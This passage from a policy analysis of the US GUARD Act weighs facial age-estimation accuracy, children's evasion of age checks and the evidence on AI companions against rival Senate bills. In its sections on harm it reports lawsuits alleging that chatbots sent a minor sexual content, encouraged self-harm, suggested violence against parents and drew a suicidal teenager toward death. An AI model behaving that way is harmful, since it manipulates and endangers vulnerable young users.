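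Some adults have no suitable document. EFF says that millions of Americans lack current government identification, an account at a major bank or stable access to digital identity systems. Its figure doesn't show how many have no permitted way to prove their age, which matters most here. Facial age estimation would help many people without documents, particularly older adults. It would help less for people who have documents but are afraid to identify themselves, such as abuse survivors and undocumented immigrants, if the software placed them near the age limit and the company then demanded identification.

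A device-level signal would need less data. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes that parents mark a child's device once so that it signals to apps and websites that the user is underage. Adults would not have to prove their age. But the signal would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and under the GUARD Act, a missing signal would not count as verification that a user is an adult.

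### How accurate age estimation is near 18

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main public test of facial age estimation. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) includes results up to August 2025. NIST runs each company's algorithm on large sets of government photographs of people whose ages are known. Because no algorithm can reliably separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, NIST tests a buffer called Challenge-25, under which anyone who appears to be 25 or older passes and everyone else must prove their age another way.

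In tests on photographs taken in immigration offices, the best algorithm at this task, from Idemia, wrongly passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds and 0.1% of 14-year-olds. The worst wrongly passed 52% of 17-year-olds. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest error rate under Challenge-25 in the May 2026 results, at 1.7%, though that figure may not cover the same ages.

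The buffer keeps most minors out, but it also stops most young adults. Idemia's algorithm passed only 3% of 18-year-olds and about 10% of 20-year-olds, so nearly all of them would need a second check. Error rates also vary between groups. One algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly passed 20% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa but about 1% of those born in Eastern Europe. Most algorithms did worse on webcam pictures taken at the border than on office photographs, and selfies taken in dim light may be harder still. NIST did not test disguises or other attempts to fool the software.

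### A worked example with a million users

Suppose a hypothetical companion app has a million users, each of whom takes one facial age check. The 900,000 adults are spread evenly between ages 18 and 71, and the 100,000 minors between 14 and 17. At the error rates NIST measured for the Idemia algorithm, a threshold of 25 would wrongly pass 0.825% of the minors, averaged over the four ages, and send 14% of the adults to a second check. With a threshold of 28, those figures would be 0.3% and 19.4%.

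| | Pass at an estimated 25 or over | Pass at an estimated 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Minors the facial check admits | 825 | 300 |
| Adults who need a second check | 126,000 | 174,600 |
| Adults refused, if 5% of those cannot or will not complete it | 6,300 | 8,730 |

The 5% figure is an assumption. Assuming that adult ages are evenly spread probably makes the technology look better than it is, because a younger group of users would send a larger share of adults to the second check. Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 would keep out another 525 minors and require 48,600 more adults to produce further proof. The bill lets the company choose the threshold, and the company has good reason to choose the higher one because it risks a fine for each violation but owes nothing to an adult it turns away.

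These numbers also apply only if each minor tries once and uses their own face. Australia bans social media accounts for under-16s, and eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a March compliance report from the country's online safety regulator, found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. The GUARD Act sets no limit on retries. NIST's work helps explain why retrying can succeed. When one of the researchers filmed himself on a phone for a minute, the estimates of his age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned. If each attempt gave a 17-year-old an independent 1.9% chance of passing, ten attempts would give them more than a 17% chance. This is only an illustration, because attempts with the same face are not really independent.

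### Evasion in Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's rule took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compared a survey of more than 4,000 parents and children before the rule with a follow-up of about 1,000 of them three months after it took effect. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. SBS reported that, in a January survey of 898 parents, about seven in ten children who had previously used social media still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok.

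The reasons children still had accounts matter more for the GUARD Act than the modest fall does. Among these children, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer used a parent's help or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The GUARD Act's account freeze would directly address the most common problem, and a typed birth date would not be enough to lift it. The Australian results that critics cite as proof that age checks fail therefore partly reflect platforms that had not carried out the checks.

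The British evidence has a similar weakness. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from the most harmful content. Ofcom, the British regulator, concluded in its first assessment of the checks, *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), that "the job is not done". Among children who were asked their age, the share who met a highly effective check had risen only from 25% to 43% by January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026).

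British surveys differ widely on how many children evade age checks. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 and found that 39% said they had got round an age check at least once. Ofcom found that only 5% of children said they had bypassed age gates, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. The BMG figure counts falsely ticking an age box or entering a false birth date, which probably explains much of the gap. Both surveys rely on what children were willing to admit, and most children in the BMG survey answered after a parent had handed them the device.

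Most of the evasion BMG found would not work against the GUARD Act's checks, because the most common way of pretending to be older was to give a false birth date. Borrowed documents are a bigger threat. About 24% of all the children had posed as someone else to pass a check, and 11% of that group had used a parent's or relative's identification, or roughly 2.6% of all the children. If the same share of the 99,175 minors who failed the facial check in the worked example passed the second check with a relative's document, about 2,600 more would get in, three times as many as would get in through the software's own errors.

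A determined teenager could also use a VPN to avoid the checks if companies checked only users who appeared to be in the United States. In BMG's survey, 10% of children said they had got round a check by changing their apparent location. VPN use in Britain roughly doubled to 1.5 million people a day when the checks began, then fell to 900,000 by November, though nobody knows how many of these users were children. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports that visits to popular pornography sites dropped sharply at the same time. That drop could include minors the checks kept out, adults who refused to identify themselves, and people of any age whose VPN made them appear to be abroad.

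In the BMG survey, 37% of children said they had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check. Under the GUARD Act, a teenager who wanted an AI companion without an age check would have to find a company that ignored the law or use software that runs privately on a computer.

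## Whether a ban would protect children, and what rules Congress could choose instead

Even a perfect age check would protect children only if AI companions harm them and they are better off without access. The bill's supporters rely mainly on families' experiences. Before the committee vote, Matt and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss sent senators a letter that hundreds of others had signed, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. They wrote that tech companies had deliberately designed products to "addict, manipulate, exploit, and abuse children and teens". They also asked the Senate not to settle for safeguards the companies already accept, or for rules that leave most of the work to parents.

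Blumenthal argued when he introduced the bill that companies had put profit ahead of child safety too often to be trusted to restrain themselves. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, endorsed the bill on similar grounds and said more than 60 organisations supported it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), another campaign group, argues that the emotional bond itself often leads to the worst outcomes. NCOSE's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* describes a boy who began having panic attacks and cut himself within months of starting to use Character.AI. His mother found that a chatbot had sent him sexual content, encouraged self-harm and suggested he consider killing his parents for limiting his screen time.

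### What the individual cases show

The best-known case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. According to her complaint, he had spent about ten months role-playing, sometimes sexually, with chatbots based on characters from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family, and a therapist who did not know about the chatbots diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. Shortly before he died, a chatbot he regarded as a girlfriend asked him to "come home" to it.

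NCOSE writes that Character.AI urged him to end his life so that they could be together. The final messages are less explicit, although the complaint also alleges that a chatbot had earlier dismissed his hesitation about suicide. The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to his parents' lawsuit. His case is a stronger argument for regulating chatbots in general than for this ban, because a general assistant such as ChatGPT may not count as an AI companion. The bill's offence on suicide covers ChatGPT either way.

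Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. Most American teenagers use chatbots, so many who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect on them. The transcripts are stronger evidence than chatbot use alone because they record how a chatbot replied to a child in danger. They justify rules on how chatbots handle such conversations, but excluding every minor from companion chatbots requires evidence about the millions of children whose families never sued.

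### Where "more than seventy percent" comes from

When he introduced the bill, Hawley said that more than seventy percent of American children were using "these AI products". The figure matches one in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Of those teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, but about 52% used one at least a few times a month. The survey did not cover younger children.

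Common Sense also defined companions broadly, as digital friends or characters for personal conversation, and it counted general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them that way. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that only 64% used any AI chatbot and 9% used Character.AI. Companions are one kind of chatbot, so Common Sense's higher figure for companions suggests that the two surveys' respondents understood the questions differently. Pew also found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, which is a better guide to how many have the kind of conversation that worries the sponsors.

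Critics also overstate the polling. R Street cites Pew to argue that more teenagers find chatbots good for their lives than bad. Pew asked teenagers what effect they expected AI to have on them over the next 20 years, and 36% said positive while 15% said negative. Those answers show optimism about AI, but they don't show that AI companions have helped anyone.

### Studies of harm and benefit

In the Common Sense survey, about a third of teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, while 39% had used social skills in real life that they had practised with one. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those who had asked considered it helpful. But people can find advice helpful when it is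 bad for them, and the study did not measure whether their health improved.

*AI Technology Panic* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,843 adolescents in China. Those with mental health problems were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This suggests that troubled teenagers seek out AI, so AI use would be associated with poor mental health even if it did them no harm. But the study covered AI tools generally, and an average across thousands of adolescents could hide severe harm to a few.

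Experiments are better at establishing cause, but the main ones recruited adults. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. Its longest experiment lasted a week. Fang and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to different kinds of ChatGPT use for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

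No published trial appears to have tested what happens when teenagers lose access to AI companions. Based on the existing evidence, it is plausible that companions seriously harm some vulnerable children and that they relieve loneliness in the short term. The evidence doesn't show that a ban would do more good than harm for the average 16-year-old. Supporters can reasonably answer that Congress need not wait for evidence of an average effect when the worst outcome is a child's death. That argument is more convincing for a narrow rule about suicidal users than for a ban that covers everyone under 18.

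### What minors would lose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, addresses the version of the bill reported by the committee in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*. ITIF argues that minors use companions to practise social skills, seek advice and get support under less pressure than they would with other people. But it exaggerates when it describes the bill as keeping children off chatbots entirely, and some of the tutors and coaches it wants to protect would not count as companions. R Street's defence of chatbots as learning aids has the same weakness now that the committee has narrowed the bill.

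ITIF's objection to a single rule for all minors is stronger. ITIF points out that a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old differ in maturity, as do two 16-year-olds. The bill treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old identically, and parents cannot make exceptions. A parent might reasonably forbid a romantic chatbot but allow a shy teenager to rehearse conversations with a friendly one.

R Street accuses lawmakers of making policy from a few worst cases. But its proposals mostly offer information, including a federal guide to companion chatbots for parents and school lessons on AI like those Idaho has adopted. They would do little for a child whose parents don't know the chatbot exists. Ambrose, who wrote ITIF's later report on chatbot safety, accepts that child suicides and other violence show a clear need for regulation. She recommends rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts,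 along with parental controls and more research.

A ban could also push teenagers towards companies that take less care. The British finding that many children choose services without age checks makes that risk credible, though the survey did not cover chatbots.

### The test Character.AI has already begun

Character.AI has excluded minors from open-ended chats since 25 November 2025, though they may still create content with its characters. NCOSE credits the GUARD Act with prompting the change. The company announced the change the day after Hawley filed the bill, but it had already faced lawsuits for a year, and those may have mattered more. Its decision supports the sponsors' claim that a company can run a chatbot service without minors. It also weakens the claim that companies never restrain themselves, although Character.AI acted only after children had died.

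Congress could learn a great deal from the exclusion about what a ban would do. Researchers could ask former users whether they now sleep better and see more of their friends, or have moved to another chatbot. Both sides cite the policy, but neither the company nor outside researchers appear to have published such results, so nobody yet knows whether it made teenagers safer.

### Parental controls

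Several senators have proposed bills that would regulate chatbots without banning AI companions for all minors. The bills differ mainly in who decides how a child may use a chatbot and who is responsible for harm.

| Bill | Who decides how a minor uses the product | Who enforces the rules | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Congress, by excluding all minors from companions | US Attorney General; states may seek injunctions | Awaiting a Senate vote |
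| CHATBOT Act | Mainly parents | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and states | Approved by the Commerce Committee |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Companies under federal safety rules, with parental settings | FTC | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Congress sets limits, which parents can tighten | FTC and states | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
| AI LEAD Act | Companies, at the risk of lawsuits | Injured users and law enforcers, in court | Introduced |

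The main rival is the *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. As introduced, it would require a family account for children under 13 and a parent's consent for teenagers. Through a family account, parents could limit a child's time on the chatbot, switch off rewards and notifications, control how long the chatbot remembers personal information, and read every conversation. The strictest settings would apply by default.

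The bill expressly does not require age verification. Its duties apply when a company knows a user is a minor, or when the circumstances make that reasonably clear. Adults would therefore keep more privacy than under the GUARD Act, but a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 might escape the controls. As introduced, the bill also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, which could leave out an assistant inside a social media app.

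Giving parents full access to a teenager's conversations can also do harm. A girl who asks a chatbot about her sexuality or her father's violence may stop asking if he can read the answers. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on EFF's behalf that the bill imposes a single federal system of parental control. Critics of the GUARD Act therefore do not necessarily support the CHATBOT Act.

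The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously, Birnbaum (2026) reported in August in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. OpenAI has welcomed the Cruz–Schatz approach, which may confirm the parents' suspicion that the industry prefers it. But NCOSE also supports the bill, so it is hard to dismiss as a measure written to suit technology companies.

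### Design duties

The SAFE KIDS Act, by John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to assess risks to children before launching a product, fix the problems they find and undergo an independent audit every year. According to the Office of Senator Curtis' *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), the bill would also prohibit manipulative behaviour that fosters unhealthy dependence or isolates children from trusted adults. This provision would address the sponsors' concern about emotional bonds without excluding all minors. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported the bill's introduction in June.

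Its age rule is broader than the GUARD Act's in that companies would have to treat every chatbot user as a child until they had verified that the user was an adult. Verification would therefore affect more people's privacy, but an adult who refused it would get the children's version instead of losing access. Fines would be smaller than under the GUARD Act, at up to $1,000 per user for safeguard failures and $10,000 for certain wilful violations.

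Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, would set different rules for different types of chatbots. Their *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), or CHAT Act 2.0, covers educational chatbots as well as companions. A companion could not keep a memory of past conversations with a minor, except as needed to comply with the law, and would have to suggest breaks. Companies would have to notify a parent if the child expressed suicidal thoughts. Minors could use a therapy chatbot only under the supervision of a licensed professional.

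These limits address how a relationship with a chatbot develops, but the bill's age check appears to accept a birth date the user types in. The bill also defines a companion by its primary purpose, so it probably wouldn't cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Husted and Kim introduced the bill in July, and it went to the Commerce Committee.

### Product liability

Hawley also supports a way to regulate AI companies without a ban. He and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue when an AI system injures them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, he compared a harmful chatbot to a defective toy car. Under the bill, a developer could be liable for a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The harms listed in the bill's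 text include death and mental anguish.

This approach would let companies offer companions to minors but make them pay if a court found that a defect had caused harm. Unlike the GUARD Act's ban, it would also protect adults. Families would still have to prove causation, which is difficult after a suicide, and compensation comes too late to help the child. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would displace only conflicting state law, so states could set stricter rules. In late August 2026, the bill tracker PolicyRisk still listed the bill as introduced.

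A right to sue is weaker if the terms of service send every dispute to private arbitration. Under the AI LEAD Act, contract terms would be unenforceable if they ruled out a forum, such as a court. Mollenkamp reported that Hawley and Durbin introduced a separate bill in November 2026 against forced arbitration when minors suffer harm online. Durbin retires in January, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner to revive either bill in the next Congress.

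### State laws and the wider fight over AI

The GUARD Act would leave in place state laws that protect minors at least as well as it does. The Tech Oversight Project lists this among the bill's merits, while ITIF complains that companies would still face different rules in different states. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. States could add protections but could not replace the ban with parental consent, because companies would still have to obey the federal rule. The CHATBOT Act and the SAFE KIDS Act would also allow stronger state laws.

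Other federal proposals could take away states' room to make their own rules. In June 2026 the White House offered to support children's online safety legislation and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether state rules on companion chatbots would survive.

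McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A narrow definition can be good drafting, as the GUARD Act's critics argue, but it can also exempt a company's most popular product. Lawmakers can judge a definition by whether the products it excludes can do the same harm. Adam Raine's case is a reason to be cautious about any definition that automatically excludes general assistants.

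Child safety bills have won votes from both parties that broader AI regulation has not. The Judiciary and Commerce committees approved their chatbot bills unanimously. Hawley and Blumenthal, however, were still asking for a vote in September on S. 2938, their separate bill on assessing AI systems. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before the election recess. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

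But agreement in committee has not produced a law. The House passed its own online safety package in June, without the Senate's proposed duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn. If they accept the White House's trade, the details of pre-emption could affect children as much as the new federal protections, because a weak national rule could displace stronger state ones.
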